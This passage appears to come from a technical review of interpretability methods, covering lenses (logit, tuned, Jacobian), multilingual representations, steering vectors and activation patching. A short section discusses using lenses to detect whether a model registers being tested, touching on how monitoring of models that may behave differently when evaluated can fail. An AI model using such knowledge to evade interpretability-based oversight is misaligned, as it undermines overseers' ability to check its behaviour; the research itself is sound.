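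The source of the text can have a similar effect. Said and colleagues compared directions from messages that people wrote in Hausa or Yoruba with directions from English messages that people had translated into the same language. For the same concept and language, the median cosine was 0.34. Noise explains some of the difference between the directions, since the translated texts usually had the lowest self-agreement. In Noël's study, directions from different pairs of test and deployment phrasings had a similar cosine, 0.37, and sampling noise wasn't the reason.

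A model may also represent a concept with more than one direction. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) describes a model's representation of whether statements are true as a cone spanned by several directions. Most of these have a cosine of almost exactly zero with the usual difference-of-averages direction. Anyone who found one of them separately and compared it with the usual direction might conclude that it had nothing to do with truth.

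Finally, the relevant difference may be small compared with everything else in the activations. *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models* (2026) found that, in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, linear probes could detect information about personas in conversations that cosine missed. The paper suggests comparing how well cosine works on the full activations, on the directions that a trained probe finds useful, and on the same number of high-variance directions. If it works only on the probe's directions, the activations contain the information but cosine on the full activations misses it. Even when two directions are perpendicular, later layers can combine them, so changing one may still alter the effect of the other.

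## Reading activations through the vocabulary

To build a "test" direction, a researcher has to write labelled prompts, whose wording affects the result. But every language model already contains tens of thousands of labelled directions, because its unembedding matrix has one vector for each token in the vocabulary. A researcher can compare an activation with all of these vectors and list the tokens that score highest. Such methods, called lenses, need no labelled prompts and can reveal concepts that nobody thought to look for. They still measure similarity, though, so a high-scoring token raises many of the same questions as a high cosine.

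### The logit lens

At its last step, a model normalises the final activation and takes its dot product with every token's unembedding vector to get the tokens' scores, or logits. The logit lens does the same with an activation h from an earlier layer. For a token y with unembedding vector γ(y),

score(y) = norm(h) · γ(y) = ‖norm(h)‖ ‖γ(y)‖ cos θ

The length of the normalised activation is the same for every token, so the ranking depends on the length of each token's vector multiplied by its cosine with the activation. Suppose norm(h) has length 1. If token A's vector has length 2 and a cosine of 0.3 with the activation, it scores 0.6. If token B's vector has length 1 and a cosine of 0.5, it scores 0.5. Token A ranks higher although its vector is less aligned with the activation.

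In a real model the gap would be much wider. RMSNorm gives the activation a length of √d before the model applies the gain. In 4,096 dimensions that length is 64, so the scores would be 38.4 and 32. Since probabilities grow exponentially with the score, the first token would be about 600 times as likely as the second.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, report that its predictions for GPT-2 moved fairly steadily towards the model's final answer from layer to layer. They explain the idea by splitting the residual stream into two parts:

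final activation = activation at layer ℓ + everything that later layers add

The logit lens sets the later layers' contribution to zero. This works if those layers add little, or if they strengthen what is already in the activation without changing how the model stores it. The method therefore assumes that all layers share the same coordinates.

The logit lens can give a different top token from the model's output when later layers transform the activation. Suppose a toy model has the unembedding vectors (1, 0) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "dog", and its later layers swap the two numbers in every activation. An activation of (0.2, 1) at layer 10 becomes (1, 0.2) at the end, so the model outputs "cat". But the logit lens applies the unembedding vectors directly to the layer 10 activation, so its top token is "dog".

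As with the films and viewers, rescaling the final coordinates can change cosines but not these scores. The score at an early layer is therefore well defined, but it may still be irrelevant, because the model never applies the unembedding directly to its early activations.

### Bias and the tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens fails on several models. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, it produced no interpretable predictions before layer 21. For BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top token in more than half of the layers was often the word the model had just received as input. This may correctly show what the activation is close to, but it doesn't help predict the model's output.

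The lens is also biased, giving some tokens too much probability on average and others too little. Belrose and colleagues compared the lens's average prediction over many texts with the model's own average prediction, and found a difference of around 4 to 5 bits for most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. At four bits, the lens typically gives the tokens the model favours about a sixteenth of the probability that the model gives them. By the same measure, the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differ by only 0.0068 bits.

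They conclude that one can't read the lens's predictions across layers as a belief that changes with new evidence, because an observer can predict in advance which direction the predictions will move. A rational agent's beliefs shouldn't be predictable in this way.

Part of the trouble comes from the large dimensions that Timkey and van Schijndel described, which occur in some layers and not in others. Even without these dimensions, the directions in which activations vary most shift gradually from layer to layer. The tuned lens corrects for this by applying a matrix A and a constant vector b, fitted separately for each layer:

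tuned lens(h) = logit lens(Ah + b)

Training adjusts A and b so that the lens's predictions match the model's final predictions as closely as possible. In the toy model, A would learn to swap the two numbers back. The tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens and predicted text far better. Lenses also worked on related models. One trained on LLaMA-13B worked nearly as well on Vicuna-13B, a chat model derived from it, as one trained on Vicuna itself.

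### The Jacobian lens

A lens that predicts the output well may be poor at showing the steps that lead to it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic propose an alternative based on cause and effect. They ask what a small change to an activation would make the model more likely to say, immediately or later in the text.

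If we add a small vector δ to the activation at layer ℓ and position t, the final activation at the same or a later position t′ changes by approximately

(∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t) δ

The expression in brackets is the Jacobian, a matrix whose entries record how much each number in the final activation changes per unit change in each number of the earlier one. Its value depends on the prompt. In a question about how many legs a spider has, strengthening "spider" makes the model more likely to say "8", but in most texts it makes the model more likely to mention spiders. Gurnee and colleagues therefore average the Jacobian over positions and over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each:

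J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over t, t′ ≥ t and passages

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

Here W_U is the unembedding matrix, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. Suppose, hypothetically, that strengthening "spider" raises the score of the word "spider" by 1 in seven of ten passages and the score of "8" by 1 in only one. The average increases are 0.7 and 0.1, so the lens outputs "spider".

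If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the Jacobian lens becomes the logit lens. In the toy model, J_ℓ is the matrix that swaps the two numbers, and the lens correctly outputs "cat". Apart from the normalisation, each token's score is the inner product of the activation and that token's row of W_U J_ℓ, so the Jacobian lens also measures similarity, but to a different set of labelled directions than the logit lens uses.

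The tuned lens tends to skip to the answer because its training rewards only a match with the final output. If an early activation contains enough information to guess what kind of word is coming, the lens can best match that output by predicting a likely word of that kind. On one prompt whose answer was "red", the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars" and then "red" in successive layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the way through the model onward. The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red", but it showed only fragments such as "vah" in layers before the 58% point.

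### How the three lenses compare

Gurnee and colleagues tested the lenses on six sets of prompts in which the model has to infer a concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. They counted a concept as recovered if it was among a lens's top tokens at any layer. The Jacobian lens did best on all six sets, and the tuned lens did worst overall, recovering almost nothing on two of them. The Jacobian lens was only modestly better than the logit lens on questions that require several steps of factual recall, but much better on poetry, typing errors, arithmetic and prompts in other languages. It still did better than the other two lenses when the researchers averaged over only ten passages.

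The lenses rank differently at predicting the next token. The tuned lens was best at every layer, and the Jacobian lens did worse than even the logit lens through most of the model. Gurnee and colleagues see the Jacobian lens's weaker prediction as an advantage, since they designed that lens to show intermediate steps. The ranking of the lenses therefore depends on what they are used for.

Comparing the two lenses shows how little we can learn from a cosine. In the first third of the model, the vectors that the logit lens and the tuned lens use for the same token had a cosine of about 0.9, yet the lenses almost never agreed on the top token. The tuned lens's matrix A was nearly the identity there, and almost all of the difference came from b. Since b is the same for every input, most of the tuned lens's advantage in those layers came from information that did not depend on the prompt.

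Between about 38% and 58% of the way through the model, the cosine between the Jacobian lens's vectors and the logit lens's rose from near 0 to about 0.7, but their top tokens still rarely matched. These are the layers where the Jacobian lens most often found steps that the logit lens missed, so the part of each vector that the two lenses don't share strongly affects what each lens finds. In the last few layers, all three lenses agree with each other and with the model's output.

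### Tests on other models

In one independent test on GPT-2 small and medium, the Jacobian lens was worse than the logit lens at recovering the model's next token in all 11 layers tested of the small model and in 22 of 23 layers of the medium one. In the remaining layer the two nearly tied, with the right token at a median rank of 221 for the Jacobian lens and 220 for the logit lens. Fitting the Jacobian lens on five times as many passages didn't help.

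Most of this is consistent with the original results, because Gurnee and colleagues also found that the Jacobian lens was bad at predicting the next token. Its losses on tokens two to five places ahead are harder to explain, since it takes later positions into account. But GPT-2 is a small model on which the logit lens works unusually well, and the test didn't cover intermediate steps that the model doesn't write out. The result doesn't refute the claim about larger models, but it is a reason not to assume that the Jacobian lens works on every model.

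A lens can score well by favouring common tokens, whatever the activation contains. In the same test, the tester kept only the largest 1% of the numbers in J_ℓ, and the resulting lens beat the logit lens in 7 of the 11 layers. But across 60 prompts, this version had only nine different top tokens, all generic filler such as commas and spaces.

Another outside group fitted the Jacobian lens to Qwen 3.6 27B, using 25 passages, and reproduced several of the original findings. This is better evidence that the method works beyond Anthropic's models, because the group looked for the intermediate steps that the lens is meant to show.

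Researchers can also check a lens by comparing it with a different kind of readout. One such readout, Patchscopes, inserts an activation into a separate prompt and uses the model's continuation to decode it. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used the logit lens to estimate when a model settles on an answer during written reasoning. It counted the model as committed when the lens gave the correct answer's token a probability above 0.3. Patchscopes agreed with the logit lens on 75.6% of steps in the middle layers and 74.7% at the final layer.

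Patchscopes detected an answer that the logit lens missed in about a quarter of steps, while the reverse almost never happened (0.0% of steps in the middle layers and 1.5% at the final layer). If Patchscopes is right in those cases, the logit lens gives few false alarms but misses many answers. Li and colleagues also report at least 99.2% agreement with tuned lenses. All of these comparisons concern one answer that the researchers knew in advance, so they don't show how reliable a lens is when someone reads its top tokens without a particular answer in mind.

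### Average slopes and fitted lines

Gurnee and colleagues call the tuned lens correlational and their own lens causal. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, show that the two approaches are mathematically closer than this suggests. If a function f turns activations into later outputs, and the activations follow a normal distribution, then the average Jacobian is exactly the slope of the best-fitting straight line:

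average of J_f(h) = Cov(f(h), h) Cov(h)⁻¹

The function f(x) = x³ is a one-dimensional example. Its slope at x is 3x². If x follows a standard normal distribution, the average slope is 3, and so is the slope of the best-fitting line, which is the average of x⁴ divided by the average of x². But if x is always either −1 or 1, the average slope is still 3, while the best-fitting line has a slope of 1.

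The two kinds of lens can therefore differ when activations aren't normally distributed. They can also differ because the final activation depends on other positions in the text. A fitted line picks up the influence of anything that tends to vary with the activation, whereas the Jacobian holds the activations at other positions fixed. The tuned lens also has a different target, since it is trained on the next token alone. An outside reviewer of the original paper noted that versions of the Jacobian lens limited to a single position did only slightly better than the logit lens, which suggests that much of the Jacobian lens's advantage comes from including later tokens.

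Yan and colleagues measured both sources of error in Qwen3-8B: the curvature that a linear approximation cannot capture and the departure from a normal distribution. Both were larger in layers farther from the output, which may explain why the Jacobian lens produces mostly noise in early layers.

Yan and colleagues also found that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the average Jacobian. Some link a position to itself or its neighbours. Others involve a few positions that affect many later ones or are affected by many earlier ones. When they averaged over only the strongest 20% of pairs, the lens's top ten tokens included the right intermediate concept at an average of 22.1 places in a prompt, up from 18.7. This number didn't improve for multi-step factual questions. The choice of passages could therefore matter a good deal, and the debate about multilingual models shows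 that it does.

### Do multilingual models think in English?

When a model answers a French question in French, the logit lens can show English words in the intermediate layers. Many researchers have taken this as evidence that the model thinks in English. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) makes the most direct case for this. As Llama-3.1-70B wrote a French sentence about a boat on a calm lake, the English words "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared in the logit lens before the model produced the French ones. Small grammatical words such as "du" and "le" didn't appear in English first.

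They had four models generate 720 sentences each and checked how often the English equivalent of a word appeared in the logit lens. For Mandarin, which has almost no words spelled as in English that could confuse the count, the share ranged from 41% in Aya-23-35B, trained on 23 languages, to 71% in Gemma-2-27B, trained mainly on English. Steering vectors computed from English text also worked better than ones computed from text in the output language.

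*Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) gives a more detailed timeline. In a condition pairing English with Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian, the logit lens probability of English function words rose from 0.012 at layer 16 to 0.47 at layer 22, then fell to 0.03 by layer 33. With Russian as the target, the probability of Cyrillic tokens stayed at 0.10 or below until layer 23 and reached 0.97 by layer 33. Experiments that transplanted activations between prompts gave roughly the same timing. These conditions included English, however, so part of its lead could come from the prompts.

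English isn't always the intermediate language. Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025), in *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, had three models translate words from English to Chinese. English dominated the middle layers of Llama 3.1-8B, while Chinese dominated most layers of Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B, a model adapted with large amounts of Chinese text. In Aya-23-8B, several languages appeared at once, including Japanese, although English was still the strongest. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) similarly found that Qwen-3 shifted towards English in earlier layers than two models adapted to Japanese did.

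### Longer vectors and shared directions

English words could also score highest without the model thinking in English. Words with the same meaning in different languages may have similar unembedding vectors that differ mainly in a component for the language. If the English vectors are also longer, English words will score highest even when the activation represents no particular language.

Suppose the first number in a vector stands for the concept "big" and the second for language, with English positive and Chinese negative. Suppose also that the unembedding vector of "big" is (0.96, 0.72), with length 1.2, and that of its Chinese equivalent, 大, is (0.8, −0.6), with length 1. An activation of (1, 0) contains the concept and nothing about language, and its cosine with both vectors is 0.8. But its dot product is 0.96 with "big" and 0.8 with 大, so the logit lens ranks the English word higher.

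The comparison between models is consistent with both explanations, because a model trained mostly on Chinese may think in Chinese or may simply have longer vectors for Chinese tokens. The difference between kinds of words is more informative. If English tokens had a general advantage, we would expect common words like "the" and "of" to benefit too, but Schut and colleagues found that these rarely appeared. However, grammatical words are also harder to find because they often lack an exact English equivalent (the French "du" means "of the").

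How models split text into tokens causes further problems. In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) point out that Llama-3 breaks the Devanagari script, which Hindi uses, into pieces smaller than a character, so the logit lens produces fragments. A language whose words rarely have their own tokens can hardly appear at the top of the list. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) addresses part of this problem by adding up the probabilities of all tokens that can begin the answer in each language.

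Text in Latin letters isn't always English. When Llama-2-13B converted the Malayalam word for "tiger" into Devanagari, the syllables "ka", "adu" and "va" appeared in the middle and upper layers, spelling the Malayalam word "kaduva" in Latin letters. Counting by script alone would have misclassified these syllables as English.

### One activation, two languages

Another problem with the Jacobian lens is that its result depends on the language of the passages used to fit it. In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) fitted one Jacobian lens on English text and another on Chinese text, then applied both to the same activations. For a Chinese prompt about the capital of the UK, the top token at layer 26 of Qwen3.5-9B was "London" with the English lens and 伦敦, the Chinese word for London, with the Chinese lens.

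The researchers also fitted pairs of lenses on different texts in the same language, to see how much disagreement comes from the choice of texts alone. For 80 prompts on Ministral-3-8B, they found:

| Lenses compared | Layer 22 | Layer 26 | Layer 28 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English and Chinese, different top token | 100% | 85% | 66% | 64% |
| Two English lenses, different top token | 8% | 1% | 1% | 4% |
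| Two Chinese lenses, different top token | 10% | 6% | 2% | 5% |
| English and Chinese, same dominant feature | 44% | 78% | 76% | 66% |

Random variation between texts is therefore far too small to explain the disagreement between languages. On Qwen3.5-9B, the English and Chinese lenses had different top tokens on 51–80% of prompts. For 39 of the 80 prompts, the most common script across layers was Latin with the English lens and Chinese with the Chinese lens. This pattern was less common with 300 texts per lens than with 100, but the overall rate of disagreement hardly changed.

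The last row of the table comes from the method that gives the paper its name. Sparse Readout Prism (SRP) trains a sparse autoencoder on the unembedding vectors, so that each one becomes a sum of a few shared features. The score of any token then splits into contributions from these features, plus an offset and a remainder:

score(y) = offset + Σ (weight of feature i in y) × (h̃ · dᵢ) + remainder

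Here h̃ is the activation after the lens transforms it, and dᵢ is the direction of feature i. "London" and 伦敦 have different unembedding vectors, but the same feature contributed most to both scores. At layer 26 of Qwen3.5-9B, the top tokens differed on 51% of prompts, while the dominant feature was the same on 75%.

The full lists of contributions from the English and Chinese lenses also overlapped, with an average cosine of about 0.70, compared with less than 0.10 for different concepts from the same kind of task. Two lenses fitted on the same language reached 0.98 to 0.99, so the fitting text made a difference. SRP also has errors of its own. Before adding the remainder, it reproduced the difference between two tokens' scores with the right sign and an error below 50% in 72–81% of cases, depending on the model.

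The results from SRP weaken one part of the evidence that language models think in English. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a Chinese prompt asking for the opposite of "small", found "big" and "bigger" in the Jacobian lens alongside the Chinese answer, and suggested that the model in some sense thinks in English. They had fitted the lens on text resembling pretraining data, which is usually mostly English, so a lens fitted on Chinese text might have shown more Chinese. The logit lens involves no fitting, so Schut and colleagues' results don't have this problem, but the problem with longer vectors still applies to them.

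The evidence supports the conclusion that the middle layers contain much content that languages share, and that the nearest tokens are often English in models trained mostly on English. It does not establish that the model computes in English, which is a claim about how the model uses that content. Exchanging English lens vectors did change the Chinese answer, but if the vectors for "big" and 大 overlap, exchanging one partly exchanges the other.

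### A word at the top of the list

A token's rank under a given lens measures closeness: the top-ranked token is the one whose vector has the largest inner product with the activation. To show that a concept can be decoded, researchers have to choose the word in advance and check that it appears when it should and not otherwise. Gurnee and colleagues did this by asking models to think about something, such as citrus fruits, while copying an unrelated sentence. The target appeared in the Jacobian lens in a substantial share of trials, and almost never without the instruction.

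Searching the lens output for anything meaningful gives much weaker evidence. For a 200-token prompt, reading ten tokens per position at each of 25 layers produces 50,000 tokens. Some will look meaningful by chance, especially to someone who already suspects what the model is doing. Finding one is a good reason to run a test with fresh prompts, but it doesn't replace that test.

Tokens can also be ambiguous. The word "test" has one unembedding vector whether it refers to a blood test, a software test or a test of the model itself, so seeing it at the top of the list doesn't show which kind of test the activation is about. He et al. found that SRP can help with this. In "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", features for software defects made the largest contributions to the lead of "bug" over "insect". They also used eight features per sense to identify the sense of 20 ambiguous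 words in new sentences. With Qwen3.5-9B, this gave the right sense 92.3% of the time, averaged across senses, compared with 40.7% for features chosen with shuffled labels.

Even when a word has the right meaning, it doesn't show the model's attitude toward the concept. When Gurnee and colleagues told models to ignore a concept, it appeared less often than when they told the models to think about it, but more often than when they didn't mention it. The lens also doesn't show how concepts relate to each other. "Test" and "real" might both appear because the model has classified the prompt as a real test, or as real and not a test.

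### Words that never appear

A word's absence is even harder to interpret, because a lens can only show concepts that have a token. For example, "prompt injection" appears as two separate words that the reader has to put together. In tests on Qwen 3.6 27B, the lens showed Chinese tokens meaning roughly "what does it mean?" on ambiguous sentences, such as lines that might come from a poem or a crossword. An English vocabulary has no single token for that phrase, so the same lens couldn't have shown it in this form on a model with only English tokens.

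Most of an activation also lies outside what the top tokens capture. For each of many concepts, Gurnee and colleagues computed a vector from prompts asking the model to talk about it. They approximated each vector as closely as they could using 16 of the Jacobian lens's vectors. The approximation accounted for only 6–7% of the original vector's variance, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.25 between the two. The rest may not all be about the concept, but it could contain a lot of information that the lens doesn't show.

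The lens may miss some concepts because of how it works. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) concludes that it is best at finding slow features that are closely coupled to the output. It could easily miss a feature that the model uses briefly and then discards. In roughly the first third of the layers, the lens shows little that is interpretable, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether the concepts are absent there or stored in a form that the lens can't read.

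In one experiment, a model continued passages of fixed-width text with line breaks in about the right place, which requires keeping track of how many characters a line contains. No numbers appeared among the lens's top tokens anywhere in the prompt. When asked how long the lines of the same passage were, the model answered "46", and numbers appeared at 20 positions. In a similar experiment, the model correctly continued a passage in the past tense, but the word "past" appeared among the top tokens only when the model was asked when the events took place. If a model can count characters without any number appearing, the absence of "test" from the top tokens is weak evidence that the model hasn't registered that it is being tested.

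## Interventions that test whether the model uses a direction

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads a passage in Spanish, the word "Spanish" appears in the Jacobian lens, but that doesn't show what the model does with it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged the lens vectors for "Spanish" and "French" in the model's activations. The model then answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked, and still detected when one of the sentences was in French.

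Across eight passages, the name of the passage's language appeared in the lens about equally often in all of these tasks, so the readout did not show which tasks depended on that name. To find out, the researchers had to intervene, which means changing an activation while the model runs and seeing how its output changes.

### Four interventions and their controls

The table shows four common ways to change an activation h, where v̂ is a direction of length 1.

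| Intervention | New activation | What a change in behaviour suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | h + αv̂ | Later layers respond to the direction |
| Ablation | h − (h · v̂)v̂ | The model was relying on what h contained along the direction |
| Patching | h + (h′ · v̂ − h · v̂)v̂, with h′ from another input | The difference between the two inputs along the direction matters |
| Swapping | h with the amounts of two concept vectors exchanged | Later layers compute with one concept as they would with the other |

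Any large enough change to a model's activations can disrupt the model, so researchers compare each intervention with random changes of the same size. Suppose that ablating a direction lowers a model's accuracy on a task from 90% to 60%. If random changes of the same size lower it to 62%, the direction has hardly any special role in the task.

Researchers also need to check abilities that shouldn't depend on the direction. Gurnee and colleagues ablated the ten most active lens vectors at every position across a range of layers. The heaviest ablation reduced accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step to nearly zero, but barely affected sentiment classification or multiple-choice knowledge questions. It also impaired translation and summarising. Performance on maths problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps.

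Ablation has two further problems. First, it sets an activation's value along a direction to zero, which may be unusual. If values along that direction normally range from 18 to 22 because of a shared offset, zero is far outside that range, and the damage may have nothing to do with the concept. Patching avoids this problem along the chosen direction by using a value from a real input. Second, ablation can have no effect even when the model uses the information, because other parts of the model may hold a copy of it or compensate for its loss.

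### Swapping parts of a concept vector

Gurnee and colleagues also tested which part of a concept vector affects what the model says. They had built each vector from prompts asking the model to talk about that concept. They split each one into an approximation by 16 lens vectors, which holds about 6–7% of the variance, and the remainder.

In the test, the model had to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and name it. The researchers replaced its choice with an item outside its ten most likely answers, for example rugby in place of soccer. They made all the changes the same size and counted how often the new item entered the model's top five answers.

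| What they swapped | Share of the concept vector's variance | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Pure lens vectors | Not applicable | 88% |
| The part inside the lens space | 6–7% | 59% |
| The remainder | About 93% | 5% |

Giving the changes equal size compares directions fairly, but it enlarges the small part almost fourfold relative to the remainder, so the success rates don't show how much each part contributes at its natural size. In a second experiment, which partly addresses this problem, the researchers added concept vectors to the model's activations and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. The remainder produced few correct reports even at several times the strength.

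They also repeated the swap of the remainder while holding the relevant lens coordinates at their original values in every layer. The success rate fell from 5% to zero, so even the small effect of this swap passed through the lens directions.

This result matters for cosine similarity because cosine weights every part of a vector by its size, whether or not that part affects the behaviour. Suppose two concept vectors of length 1 each have 6.5% of their squared length inside the lens space. If they are identical outside that space and opposite inside it, their cosine is 0.935 − 0.065 = 0.87. If they are perpendicular outside it and identical inside it, their cosine is only 0.065. By cosine, the first pair is similar and the second is unrelated, but the second pair would have much more similar effects on which concept the model names.

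The test favours the lens vectors, because the researchers built them from their effect on the model's words and the task was to say a word. The remainder could matter for other behaviour, such as continuing a passage in Spanish. But most of the similarity between two vectors can come from parts that hardly affect the behaviour being tested.

### France, Paris and the missing step

Questions with an unstated intermediate step are a harder test, because the concept that the researchers change doesn't appear in the model's output. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to connect webs to spiders and spiders to eight. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated the test on 50 such prompts, replacing each intermediate concept with a random one from the same category.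 The answer fit the new concept in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Overlap between vectors could produce the same result without any intermediate step. For example, a prompt might ask for the capital of the country that makes champagne. The vectors for "France" and "Paris" may point in similar directions, as may those for "China" and "Beijing". If the cosine between "China" and "Beijing" were 0.3, adding 10 units along "China" would also add 3 units along "Beijing". That might be enough to change the answer to "Beijing" even if the model never looked up China's capital.

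If overlap were the explanation, swapping the countries and swapping the capitals should begin to work at the same depth in the model. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by applying both swaps to different ranges of layers. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect a median of about 17% earlier than swapping the answer, which is good evidence that the model uses the intermediate concept before it has computed the answer. However, outside researchers using Qwen 3.6 27B found some prompts on which the two swaps were about equally effective, so overlap may still explain part of the effect in some cases.

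The same swap can also change the answers to different questions. When the researchers swapped "France" for "China", the model gave China's capital, language or continent, depending on the question. Across 16 questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps produced the correct answer for the swapped-in concept in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swaps.

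Swaps failed mostly when the original concept's lens vector had a low cosine with the activation before the intervention. Countries had the highest cosines and were the easiest to swap, while number words had the lowest and were hard to swap. The model may handle small numbers some other way, or the lens vectors for number words may not match how it stores them.

Finally, the researchers repeated the component test with vectors built without the lens. For each intermediate concept, such as China, they averaged activations over prompts that implied it through different clues, then subtracted the average for all the intermediates. The part inside the lens space accounted for roughly 10–15% of the variance. Swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of 90 prompts, about the same as the 60% for pure lens vectors. Swapping the remainder worked in 28%, which fell to 6% when the researchers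 held the lens coordinates fixed. The remainder therefore affected the answer mostly by changing the lens part in later layers. This suggests that a direction outside the lens space may hold an earlier form of the same information.

### Different vectors with similar effects

Successful steering doesn't show that a model has only one direction for a concept. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour alone can never single out one steering vector. For small changes, steering with v changes the output scores by approximately

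change in output = α J v

where J is the Jacobian from the activation to the output for that prompt. If some vector v₀ has no effect, so that Jv₀ = 0, then v and v + v₀ have the same effect. For example, if later layers read only the first of two numbers, (1, 0) and (1, 5) steer the model identically, although their cosine is only 0.20.

The argument is correct if such a v₀ exists. But J varies from prompt to prompt, so v₀ must have no effect on the output for any prompt. Language models also have more output scores than activation dimensions, so there may be no vector with exactly zero effect. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how much a vector can change in a real model without changing the output.

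Venkatesh and Kurapath tested steering vectors for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They built each steering vector from 50 pairs of prompts, added random vectors perpendicular to it, and had classifiers score the resulting text. They measured differences with Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and treated values below 0.2 as negligible. With ten random vectors per trait, the average d between steering with and without the random vector was 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen.

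They also compared v with the direction in which the activations for the same prompts varied most. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but d never exceeded about 0.25. For sentiment in Llama, the vectors with a cosine of −0.54 gave a d of 0.19.

This is weaker evidence than it seems. The first comparison only shows that adding v₀ to v doesn't spoil v's effect, since the sum still contains all of v. In the second, d compares the two steered models with each other and not with the unsteered model, so it would also be small if neither vector had much effect.

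The output scores are stronger evidence against the claim that the added vectors have no effect. For formality in Qwen, steering with v moved the scores by a distance of 43.7, and adding a perpendicular vector of the same length moved them by another 40.9. For truthfulness, the figures were 113.1 and 118.2. The added vectors therefore changed the scores about as much as v did, even though the trait classifiers barely detected the change.

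Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that these shifts were 27–53% smaller than the distance between the outputs from v and from a random vector of the same length. But v and a perpendicular vector of equal length are √2 times as far apart as v and v + v₀. If the model responds equally to every direction, this difference in distance alone would make the shifts about 29% smaller, and for Qwen they were 27–33% smaller. In another test, d also reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness, which they attribute to noisy classifiers.

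*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* gives further evidence that different vectors can have similar steering effects. It built vectors for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in different directions but performed similarly overall, and they tended to work well or badly on the same behaviours. So a low cosine between two steering vectors doesn't show that they control different things.

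Venkatesh and Kurapath also estimated how many directions have no effect, by counting those along which activations hardly vary. In Llama, activations varied appreciably along only about 60 of 4,096 directions. But changing activations along a direction where they normally hardly vary can still have a large effect, and a dispute about patching centres on this possibility.

### Patching through a dormant pathway

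Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how patching a direction can change the output as intended even if the model doesn't normally use that direction. Their toy network turns an input x into three hidden numbers and then into an output:

hidden = (x, 0, x), output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third = x

The first number varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output but is always 0, so it is dormant. Only the third carries the input to the output.

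Suppose we run the network on x = 1 and patch in the value for x = 5 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the first two hidden numbers. The hidden numbers change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch produces this output by carrying the difference between the inputs from the first number into the dormant second number, but the result looks exactly like a successful patch of the input's value.

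Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small on sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", where the model should answer "Mary". The order of the first two names helps the model find the answer. They used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find a direction for name order. DAS trains a direction so that patching it changes the output in the desired way. They scored each patch by how much it reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A score of 100% removes the preference, and a higher score reverses it.

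| What they patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The part of that direction that later components read | 13.5% | 127.5% |

In the MLP, most of the learned direction's effect depended on a part of the direction that doesn't affect the layer's output. Patching the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the correct answer. In the residual stream, the learned direction still had its effect after the part that doesn't affect the relevant attention heads was removed, which suggests that the model uses this direction.

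*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) objects that the test can reject directions that everyone agrees are faithful. In the toy network, (0, 0, 1) is the obvious faithful direction. The part of it that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and Wu and colleagues calculate that patching with this part moves the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5.

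That calculation leaves the part at its shorter length, but patching along a direction normally requires a vector of length 1. After rescaling the part to length 1, the output reaches 5, so the faithful direction passes. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the loss larger, but here it removes the loss. Their broader objection still holds for the toy network, because the illusory direction also passes the corrected test. The network's only output depends on a single direction, so both patches reduce to the same one. GPT-2's MLP layer has 768 outputs, so the test may be better able to distinguish directions there.

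Wu and colleagues also point out that patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, which they consider a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued in their original paper that several components often share a signal, so a component matters if patching it removes nearly half of the model's preference, even if patching it alone rarely changes the answer.

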